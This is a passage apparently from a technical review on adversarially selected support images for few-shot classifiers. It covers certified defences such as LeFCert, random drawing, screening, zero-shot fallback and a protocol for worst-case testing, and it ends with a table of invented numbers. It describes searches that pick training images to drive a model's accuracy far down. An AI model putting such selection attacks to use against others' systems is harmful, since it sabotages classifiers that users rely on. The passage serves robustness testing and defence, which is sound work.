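Suppose a class has five images at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 from the query, and M is 2, so only the middle distance, 0.4, counts. An attacker who replaces one image can move the middle distance anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Replacing two images widens the range to 0.2–0.9, and replacing three gives the attacker full control of it. LeFCert certifies a prediction if the winning class still wins when the attack raises its score as much as possible and lowers the rival's as much as possible. This must hold however the attacker divides the replacements among the classes.

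The next table shows the share of 500 queries that LeFCert classified correctly and certified, with five classes and ten images of each. FCert is an earlier method that works the same way but doesn't use class names.

| Replaced images, out of 50 | CIFAR-FS, FCert | CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | tieredImageNet, LeFCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | 61% | 96% | 85% |
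| 4 | 37% | 90% | 71% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee covers at most four replaced images because M is 4, and an attacker who replaces five can put them all in one class. In general, M can't exceed (K − 1)/2, so trimming protects a class only if most of its images are sound. It can tolerate two bad images per class at five shots and none at one shot.

The guarantee also covers an adversary who picks up to four of the 50 images from a pool. It doesn't apply when the adversary picks all 50, because it ensures only that predictions match those from the clean support set, and in that case there is no clean set.

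Class names don't fully close this gap, because the support images also determine how much the names count. Lai and colleagues' first formula uses similarities and, as they intend, gives a name more weight when the support images lie close to it. Their version with distances does the opposite. Suppose a query is at distance 0.70 from its own class's name and 0.78 from a rival's, while the support images are at distance 0.80 from their name in the right class and 0.70 in the rival class. With λ = 25, the name terms are 25 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 14.0 for the right class and 25 × 0.70 × 0.78 = 13.65 for the rival. The lower term favors the rival, although the query is closer to the right name. An adversary could exploit this by picking support images that lie far from their class name.

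Two variants can certify some predictions even with nine altered images, but they assume that the attacker changes each image's pixels by only a tiny amount. Replacing an image with a different photograph changes the pixels far more than that, so these variants don't apply to adversarial selection.

### Controlling how the set comes together

The simplest remedy is a larger support set. When researchers tested this against the greedy search, using ten images per class instead of one helped on CIFAR-FS but hardly at all on FC100, so adding a few images does not guarantee protection.

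Drawing the training images at random prevents the adversary from choosing them. In the earlier pool of snails and telephones, only about one in 430 random pairs reverses the classifier. The defender has to draw the images after the pool is complete. Random drawing also can't fix a pool that contains only side views.

Drawing the training set at random also makes a certificate more useful. If an attacker contributed 5% of the pool, a random set of 50 images would have about a 90% chance of containing at most four of the attacker's images, which is within LeFCert's limit. If the attacker contributed 10%, the chance would fall to 43%.

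A defender can also choose images deliberately. *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) trains a selection policy for models that outline anatomical structures in medical images. The policy's support sets gave better outlines than those of competing strategies at every set size, and larger pools seemed to help. But an attacker who knows the selection rule could supply images it is likely to pick, which random selection would make harder.

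### Screening and repairing images

People can't reliably spot harmful support images by eye, but an automatic check could predict accuracy from the images. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each class's embeddings and calculate how much the classes overlap in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*. For two classes with round Gaussians of standard deviation σ and centres r apart, the predicted accuracy is Φ(r/(2σ)), the share of a standard Gaussian below r/(2σ).

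With few images, the measured class centres tend to be too far apart. The squared distance between them is too large by Tr(Σ_a + Σ_b)/k on average, where k is the number of images per class and the trace sums the variances of both classes over all dimensions. Bendou and colleagues subtract this amount. On 1,000 random tasks per dataset, the corrected predictions were more accurate than leave-one-out cross-validation when labelled images were few. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each support image on a classifier built from the others.

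The method assumes independent random draws, and selection violates this assumption. In the earlier pool, the ten snails closest to the telephones average about 0.34, and the ten telephones closest to the snails average about −0.34. The standard deviation within each group is only about 0.3, because all ten images come from the same tail. The formula predicts roughly 85% accuracy for a classifier trained on these images, but it gets about 98% of queries wrong. Cross-validation would fail too, because each chosen snail lies close to the other chosen snails. Neither check works at one shot, because both need a second image per class.

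Other researchers try to repair unusual images. In *FSL-Rectifier*, Bai, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a generative network to combine the appearance of a test animal with the pose of an animal from the training classes. For example, the network can use a side view of a wolf to generate a front view. The classifier then averages the embeddings of the original and three generated images, with half the weight on the original.

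On random one-shot tasks with animal faces, using generated copies of the images raised the accuracy of prototypes from 54.64% to 57.90%. Rotating the images or changing their colours lowered accuracy slightly. Most of the gain came from changing the support images, which alone gave 57.61%. Averaging four real photographs for each support and query image worked far better, giving 80.20%. On a second dataset, of mammals, generated copies added one point and real photographs added 33 points.

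Bai and colleagues didn't test their method on adversarially chosen training sets. It might help if an image misleads the classifier because of its pose, but if the cause is unusual colouring or fur, the copies of that image would have it too.

### Falling back on the unadapted model

The surest defence against a bad support set is to classify from class names alone, as a CLIP-type model can, so that the choice of images cannot affect the result. However, this sacrifices much accuracy on datasets where names work badly, such as CHMNIST, where even one image per class doubled the accuracy.

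A few trusted labelled images, collected separately from the support set, can help the user decide whether to use the adapted model. If the unadapted model is right 54% of the time and a bad support set has reduced the adapted model's accuracy to 5%, the first would get about 11 of 20 trusted images right and the second about one. The user would almost certainly notice that difference, but distinguishing 54% accuracy from 50% would take hundreds of images.

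Very small validation sets are less useful for finer choices of settings. Tests of *LAMP*, the training-free method for correcting CLIP's scores, varied the number of validation images used to choose its settings, with ten new four-shot support sets. On satellite images, one validation image per class led to the same "global-only" setting in 19 of 20 cases. With four per class, the method gained an average of 3.3 points with one CLIP network and 4.9 with another.

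The user can also add the trusted images to the support set. In the snail example, ten chosen images per class put the two prototypes in the wrong order. Adding four typical images to each class would move the prototypes to about −0.33 and 0.33, restoring the right order and the full 97.7% accuracy. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so accuracy would probably recover less fully.

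## How to design and report a worst-case test

Few of these remedies have been tested against a search for bad support sets. The published searches also differ in their pools, budgets and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. A tester can avoid most of these problems by working in the following order.

1. Choose the tasks, the number of images per class and the accuracy measure before running any model. Otherwise, hard classes could cause damage that the tester blames on the images.
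2. Check the pool's labels and decide how unusual an image may be, so that any failure comes from examples that a user could reasonably have supplied.
3. Divide the images into a pool, a guide set and a scoring set. The search picks images from the pool and measures accuracy on the guide set. The scoring set stays untouched until the end, because a search partly exploits chance features of the images that guide it.
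4. Draw random support sets from the same pool, to find out how the model normally performs.
5. Search from several starting points with a stated budget, because a single search can get stuck.
6. Adapt the model again to the worst set found and measure its accuracy on the scoring set. If adaptation involves randomness, repeat it with new seeds and average the results.
7. When comparing models, search against each one and also exchange the sets, because a set chosen against one model may miss another's weaknesses.

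### Tasks and class sizes

Agarwal and colleagues averaged their random-draw results over 1,000 tasks with 50 query images per class, but their one-shot worst-case results over 500 tasks with 200 query images per class. With so many tasks, the averages are still comparable, but the results can't be compared task by task. Using the same tasks and query images for both would allow that comparison.

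It is also worth running fewer tasks and searching each one several times. On CIFAR-FS, MetaOptNet-SVM's one-shot worst cases had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across tasks, so 100 tasks would estimate the mean to within about ±0.6 points. Five searches on each of 100 tasks take as much compute as one search on each of 500, about three million adaptations. At ten shots the standard deviation can reach 16 points, in which case 100 tasks estimate the mean only to within ±3 points. For ranking models, 200 tasks per dataset may be enough, since Basu and colleagues got the same order of models with 200 as with 600.

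Most tests use equal numbers of images per class, which is convenient but often unrealistic. In the skin dataset that Kang and colleagues used, 4,693 of the 7,008 test images show common moles and only 80 show the rarest of the seven classes. A random sample of 35 images in these proportions would include about 23 moles and have a 67% chance of missing the rarest class. With 112 images, an average of 16 per class, that chance would still be 28%. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* therefore samples medical support sets in natural proportions, averages over 50 samples, and relies on class names when a class has no images.

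Unequal class sizes also affect what an adversary can do, because one bad image matters far more in a class with a single example than in a class with 23. A test with five images of each class would understate the danger to rare classes and overstate the danger to common ones. It is best to run both this balanced test and one with natural class counts. In the natural version, a random sampler should set the counts before the search begins, so that the adversary still chooses only the images.

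With natural proportions, ordinary accuracy is a poor target. A classifier that called every skin image a mole would score 67%, more than any of the 13 methods that Kang and colleagues compared, averaged over shots. The two methods with the highest average accuracy across all eleven datasets also change places with the measure:

| Skin images, averaged over shots | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, CVaR20 | Macro-F1, mean | Macro-F1, CVaR20 |
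|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCoOp | 59.23 | 54.90 | 27.05 | 25.30 |
| PARA | 53.21 | 43.24 | 33.71 | 30.03 |

An adversary who minimised ordinary accuracy here would mostly cause errors on moles. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, gives the rare classes equal weight. The two measures can favour different settings of the same method. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation* has a setting for how common it assumes a missing class to be. At one shot, raising it from 1/16 to 1/2 of the frequency of the rarest observed class increased balanced accuracy from 53.3% to 58.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 65.7% to 62.5%.

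### Labels and unusual images

Five people checking 400 images in each of five classes would make 10,000 judgements per task. Checking only the images that the search selects takes far less work, since there are five per task at one shot and 50 at ten. The tester should mix these with random images from the pool, without telling the checkers which are which. If the checkers reject a selected image, the tester removes it from the pool and resumes the search. The tester can also compare the rejection rates for selected and random images to see whether the search favours wrong labels, which nobody has yet measured for few-shot tests.

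Some images have a defensible label but are useless as examples. ORBIT, the collection of phone videos by blind people, marks frames in which the object doesn't appear. Basu and colleagues didn't use these marks in their analysis of difficult sets. A tester should use them to remove those frames from the pool, because a frame without the object can't show a classifier what the object looks like.

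A limit on unusual images can also decide the result. In the one-dimensional example with snails centred at −2, telephones at +2 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst pair in the pool gave an accuracy of about 2%. If we remove every image more than two standard deviations from its class mean, which is fewer than 5% of them, all remaining snails lie below 0 and all remaining telephones above it. No pair can then reverse the classifier, and the worst accuracy rises to 75%.

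A tester could make a fragile model look safe by removing a few unusual images from the pool. If the tester measures unusualness with the model's own embeddings, this removes the images that the model embeds badly, which are the ones the test is supposed to find. Human judgement, recorded viewpoints or an unrelated network would be fairer, though an unrelated network may share some of the model's mistakes. Whichever measure the tester uses, the report should give the worst case for both the full pool and the trimmed one.

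Whether to limit how unusual the selected images can be depends on the claim being tested. A hostile supplier has no reason to choose typical images and only needs its choices to get past whoever checks the data. Random draws need no limit either, since on average they include unusual images at the same rate as the pool. A limit makes most sense for a claim about careful users, who would throw away a blurred photograph but might well keep a side view.

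### Separate images for searching and scoring

The two main search studies, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Basu and colleagues, scored each selected support set on the queries that had guided its selection, not on a separate set. Basu and colleagues also tested their other networks on those same queries.

One of Basu and colleagues' fungi tasks, on which accuracy was 23%, suggests how this can exaggerate the damage. For one class, all the selected support images have vegetation in the background, but only one of the query images does. The pool evidently contains many fungi among vegetation, so a new batch of queries would probably include more of them, and the classifier would do better.

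The size of this search bias depends mainly on the number of queries. Suppose that a one-shot search tries 6,000 support sets and the lowest score is 5%. If all the sets had the same true accuracy and their scores differed only by independent chance, the lowest score would typically lie about 3.6 standard errors below the true accuracy. By the binomial distribution, the true accuracy could then be as high as about 8% with 1,000 queries and 21% with 75.

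Greedy search can exploit chance more effectively, because it builds on its earlier choices. Suppose that each of the five images contributes an equal, independent share of the chance error. The best of 400 images lies about 2.97 standard deviations out, so the best five together reach

5 × 2.97 / √5 ≈ 6.6 standard errors.

The last column of the table adds the strict limit from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers all ten trillion support sets in the pool.

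| Queries guiding the search | Measured accuracy | True accuracy, 6,000 unrelated sets | True accuracy, chance errors add up | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | about 8% | about 11% | 18% |
| 75 | 5% | about 21% | about 39% | 52% |

Real support sets differ a great deal in their true accuracy, so a search can find sets whose true accuracy is low, not just sets that scored low by chance. The actual bias is therefore probably smaller than in the middle columns. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 queries. Among their 18 one-shot results, the smallest gap between average and worst-case accuracy is 24.6 points, for MAML on FC100, and MetaOptNet-SVM's gap on CIFAR-FS is 65.5 points. Search bias can't explain gaps that large, but with 75 queries it could account for half of MetaOptNet-SVM's gap.

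The bias in Basu and colleagues' results is harder to estimate. FastDiffSel takes a single step instead of trying thousands of sets, so chance should affect its results less. But the tasks in their viewpoint analysis had only ten queries per class, and the drops they report on Meta-Dataset are 20 to 30 points, less than half of Agarwal and colleagues' largest gaps. Testing the published support sets on new images would measure the bias with little extra work. When researchers altered pixels instead of choosing images, accuracy was 7 to 17 points higher on new queries than on the queries used to guide the attack.

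Choosing the lowest of many random draws creates the same bias. The worst of the 500 episodes that Fu and colleagues plotted scored 37.33% on 75 queries. About a quarter of the variance in scores comes from using so few queries, so the same classifier's expected score on new queries is about 46%.

A result on the images that guide a search can be a poor predictor of the result on test images. In a recent search for good settings, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tuned a vision-language model, Gemma 4, on nine object-detection datasets with ten annotated images each. For each dataset, the search held back some of these images and chose the settings that scored best on them. The chosen settings improved average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, by a mean of 10.7 points over the untuned model on the held-back images, but by only 0.7 on the test images. The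 score for one dataset rose from 2.5 to 48.0 on the held-back images but only from 18.5 to 24.3 on the test images. The score for another rose by 10.9 points on the held-back images and fell by 2.9 on the test images. An adversary who searches for bad support sets with a handful of queries could similarly overestimate how much those sets reduce test performance.

For datasets with 600 images per class, a reasonable division is 300 for the pool, 150 to guide the search and 150 for scoring. With five classes, the 750 scoring images are enough to measure an accuracy of 10% to within about 2 points. A pool of 300 images per class contains only a quarter as many one-shot sets as a pool of 400, but its most unusual image is still about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.0 for the larger pool. If images are scarce, the tester can search twice, swapping the guide and scoring sets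 the second time, and average the two final scores.

Related images should stay in the same set. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so putting one in the guide set and the other in the scoring set would defeat the purpose of separating the sets. For ORBIT, this means dividing the data by video. Kang and colleagues divided their medical datasets by image, so two scans of the same patient could end up in different sets.

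### How hard to search

The lowest accuracy a search finds, like accuracy on a fixed benchmark, is only an upper limit on the true worst case, because a worse training set may remain untried. A crude search can be enough to prove that a model can fail. But to argue that a model is robust, a tester has to show that a good search found no training set that makes it fail, since a weak search can miss such sets.

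Basu and colleagues' experiments show how much the search can matter. In one version they tried to find the support set that maximised the prototype loss, and in another the support set least similar to the queries according to Task2Vec, a method that summarises a whole task as a vector. The selection was otherwise the same. The table gives percent accuracy over 600 tasks per dataset.

| Quantity maximised | Traffic signs | Quick Draw | ImageNet | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | Average of ten datasets |
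|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype loss | 11.4 | 8.2 | 30.5 | 43.8 | 38.7 |
| Task2Vec distance | 39.2 | 32.1 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 54.1 |

A tester who had tried only the second search would have reported a worst case 15 points too high on average. More computation doesn't always help. FastDiffSel found easier sets when it took more than one step, possibly because most of the weights are zero after the first step. The tester should therefore keep the worst set found at any stage, not the last one.

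Restarts protect against local minima. In the one-dimensional example for greedy search, half of the random starts led to the true worst case, so five restarts would miss it only 3% of the time. If only one start in ten led there, it would take 22 restarts to bring the risk of missing it down to 10%. The proportion isn't known in advance, but the results give some indication of whether more restarts would help. If most restarts end at about the same accuracy, further ones probably won't find a much lower one, but they might if the lowest result turned up only once. One of the restarts can begin from FastDiffSel's set, which takes almost no extra computation.

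The budget should be a number of adaptations, since running times depend on the hardware. Plotting the lowest accuracy so far against the number of adaptations shows whether the search was still making progress when it stopped. The same plot should include the lowest accuracy from an equal number of random draws. If a search with 6,000 adaptations reaches 40% accuracy and the lowest of 6,000 random draws is 42%, either bad sets are rare or the search is poor, and the tester should try another search before calling the model robust.

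Randomness in training can also make a support set look worse than it is. If results for the same set vary by 3 points between seeds, and the search trains once on each of 400 equally good candidates, the worst will look about 9 points worse than it is. Averaging three seeds for every candidate reduces this to about 5 points but triples the training compute. It is usually better to search with one seed, retrain on the few worst sets with several new seeds, and report the average for the worst of them on the scoring images. Prototypes and ridge regression need only one run.

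### Comparing two models

To compare models A and B, the tester searches against each with the same budget, then tests each model on the sets found against the other. For each task, a model's searched worst case is its lowest accuracy on any set from either search. Cross-testing can reveal a worse set that a model's own search missed. For example, if the search against A lowers its accuracy to 20% but a set found against B lowers it to 12%, A's searched worst case is 12%. The tester should use the guide images to choose the worst set and report the model's accuracy on the scoring images.

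Testing each model on the sets chosen against the other also shows how far they share weaknesses, and adding sets chosen against a third, unrelated model makes the comparison fairer. Even with equal search budgets, a higher worst-case accuracy doesn't prove that a model is more robust, because the search may suit one model better, as FastDiffSel suits prototype classifiers. The evidence that model A is more robust is stronger if several kinds of search give the same result and the curves for both models have levelled off.

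Comparing the models on the same tasks removes much of the noise. Suppose each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks and the two models' accuracies have a correlation of 0.7. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of 7.7 points on shared tasks, against 14.1 if each model gets its own tasks, so a paired test needs 30% as many tasks.

The choice of statistical test can change which method appears better. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (2024) examined comparisons between few-shot methods on random tasks. The usual confidence intervals are computed from tasks that can share images, so they don't account for the limited number of images in the dataset. Of 114 differences that looked significant by these intervals, 27 lost significance when no image could recur but regained it in a paired test. A paired test failed to confirm another 12. In one comparison,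 on traffic signs, fine-tuning a DINO network looked significantly better than prototypes on CLIP features by the usual intervals but significantly worse in the paired test. The drawback of using each image only once is that larger query sets leave fewer tasks.

If the claim is about new kinds of data, each dataset counts as one observation. Kang and colleagues compared their method with 12 others across 11 datasets, using a paired rank-based test corrected for the number of comparisons. Their method's average CVaR20 was 6.1 points higher than Tip-Adapter's, and it won on nine datasets, but the corrected p-value was 0.065, so its lead in the bad draws could still be due to chance.

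The single worst episode is an especially unreliable basis for ranking methods. In Fu and colleagues' one-shot results, Negative-Cosine has the lowest worst-episode accuracy of six methods (24.27%, against 30.67% for MixtFSL), but it beats MixtFSL on the mean of the ten worst episodes (36.13% against 35.07%). Fu and colleagues nevertheless write that the two measures rank methods consistently.

### Whether an unlikely training set matters

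A support set that would turn up once in several billion random draws hardly matters to a user who draws images at random. If such a set has a probability of 1.5 in 10 billion and a million users each draw one set, the chance that any of them gets it is about 0.015%. Fu and colleagues point out that a real user gets only one episode. That is a good reason to look beyond the mean, but this one episode is also very unlikely to be the worst in the pool.

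A company that promises safe operation with images from untrusted suppliers needs the worst case found by search, because an attacker who controls the support set doesn't draw it at random, and CVaR20 over random draws would hide the risk. If the company instead promises reliable results for honest users, it needs quantiles or CVaR20 over random draws, since the searched worst case would greatly exaggerate the risk to those users.

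A reliability claim based on random draws needs enough of them to include some of the worst support sets. For 95% confidence that the lowest-scoring draw is among the worst 20% of support sets, a tester needs 14 draws. Reaching the worst 5% takes 59 draws, the worst 1% takes 299, and the worst 0.1% takes 2,995. Estimates of CVaR20, the mean accuracy over the worst 20% of support sets, also depend on the number of draws. If accuracies are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard error of CVaR20 is about 2.4 points with 20 draws, a third of the standard deviation, and about 1.1 points with 100.

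The draws should also resemble the sets that users collect. Drawing images independently from a large pool treats each image as coming from a different situation, but a user who photographs all five objects in a dark kitchen produces five dark images. For ORBIT, Basu and colleagues built each task, with or without clutter, from a single user's videos, and a reliability test could draw its support sets the same way. Bad sets might be much more common in these draws than in independent ones.

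An attacker who controls only some of the training images falls between the two cases. The tester can draw the other images at random, use the search to choose the attacker's images, and report the average and CVaR20 over many random draws. At five shots, for instance, the search might replace one image per class. This test would probably be more useful to most companies than one in which the attacker chooses every image.

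### A table of results

Basu and colleagues recommend reporting the mean accuracy on difficult tasks, with its 95% confidence interval, next to the accuracy on ordinary tasks. For models that can work from class names, the report should also include the accuracy without support images, because even typical support sets can lower accuracy. On knee X-rays, 12 of the 13 methods Kang and colleagues tested averaged below the unadapted model's 39.80%.

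The following table uses invented numbers for an invented classifier. The classifier adapts using class names and one image per class, with no randomness. The test has 100 five-way tasks, with 300 pool images, 150 guide images and 150 scoring images per class. For each task, the tester adapted the classifier to 22,500 random draws, then another 22,500 times during the search. At 60 milliseconds per adaptation, the whole test would take about 75 hours. All accuracies are measured on the scoring images and averaged over the tasks.

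| Measure (invented data) | Result | What it allows the tester to say |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of random draws | 74.0% | A user with random images from this pool can expect about this accuracy. |
| Spread (standard deviation within a task) | 6.0 points | Changing only the support images often moves accuracy by this much. |
| CVaR20 | 65.6% | In the unluckiest fifth of draws, users average this accuracy. |
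| Lowest of 22,500 random draws | 51.2% | Bad luck alone will very rarely push accuracy much below this. |
| Searched worst case | 22.6% ± 1.6 (18.3% on the guide images) | An attacker who picks all five images can lower average accuracy at least this far, but the test doesn't show that it falls below the 20% expected from guessing. |
| Zero-shot baseline (class names only) | 66.0% | The support images don't help in the unluckiest fifth of draws, and an attacker who controls only the images can't lower this figure. |
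| Search budget | 5 restarts of 3 greedy passes; the last restart lowered the mean by 0.3 points | The search had nearly levelled off, but a different method might still find worse sets. |
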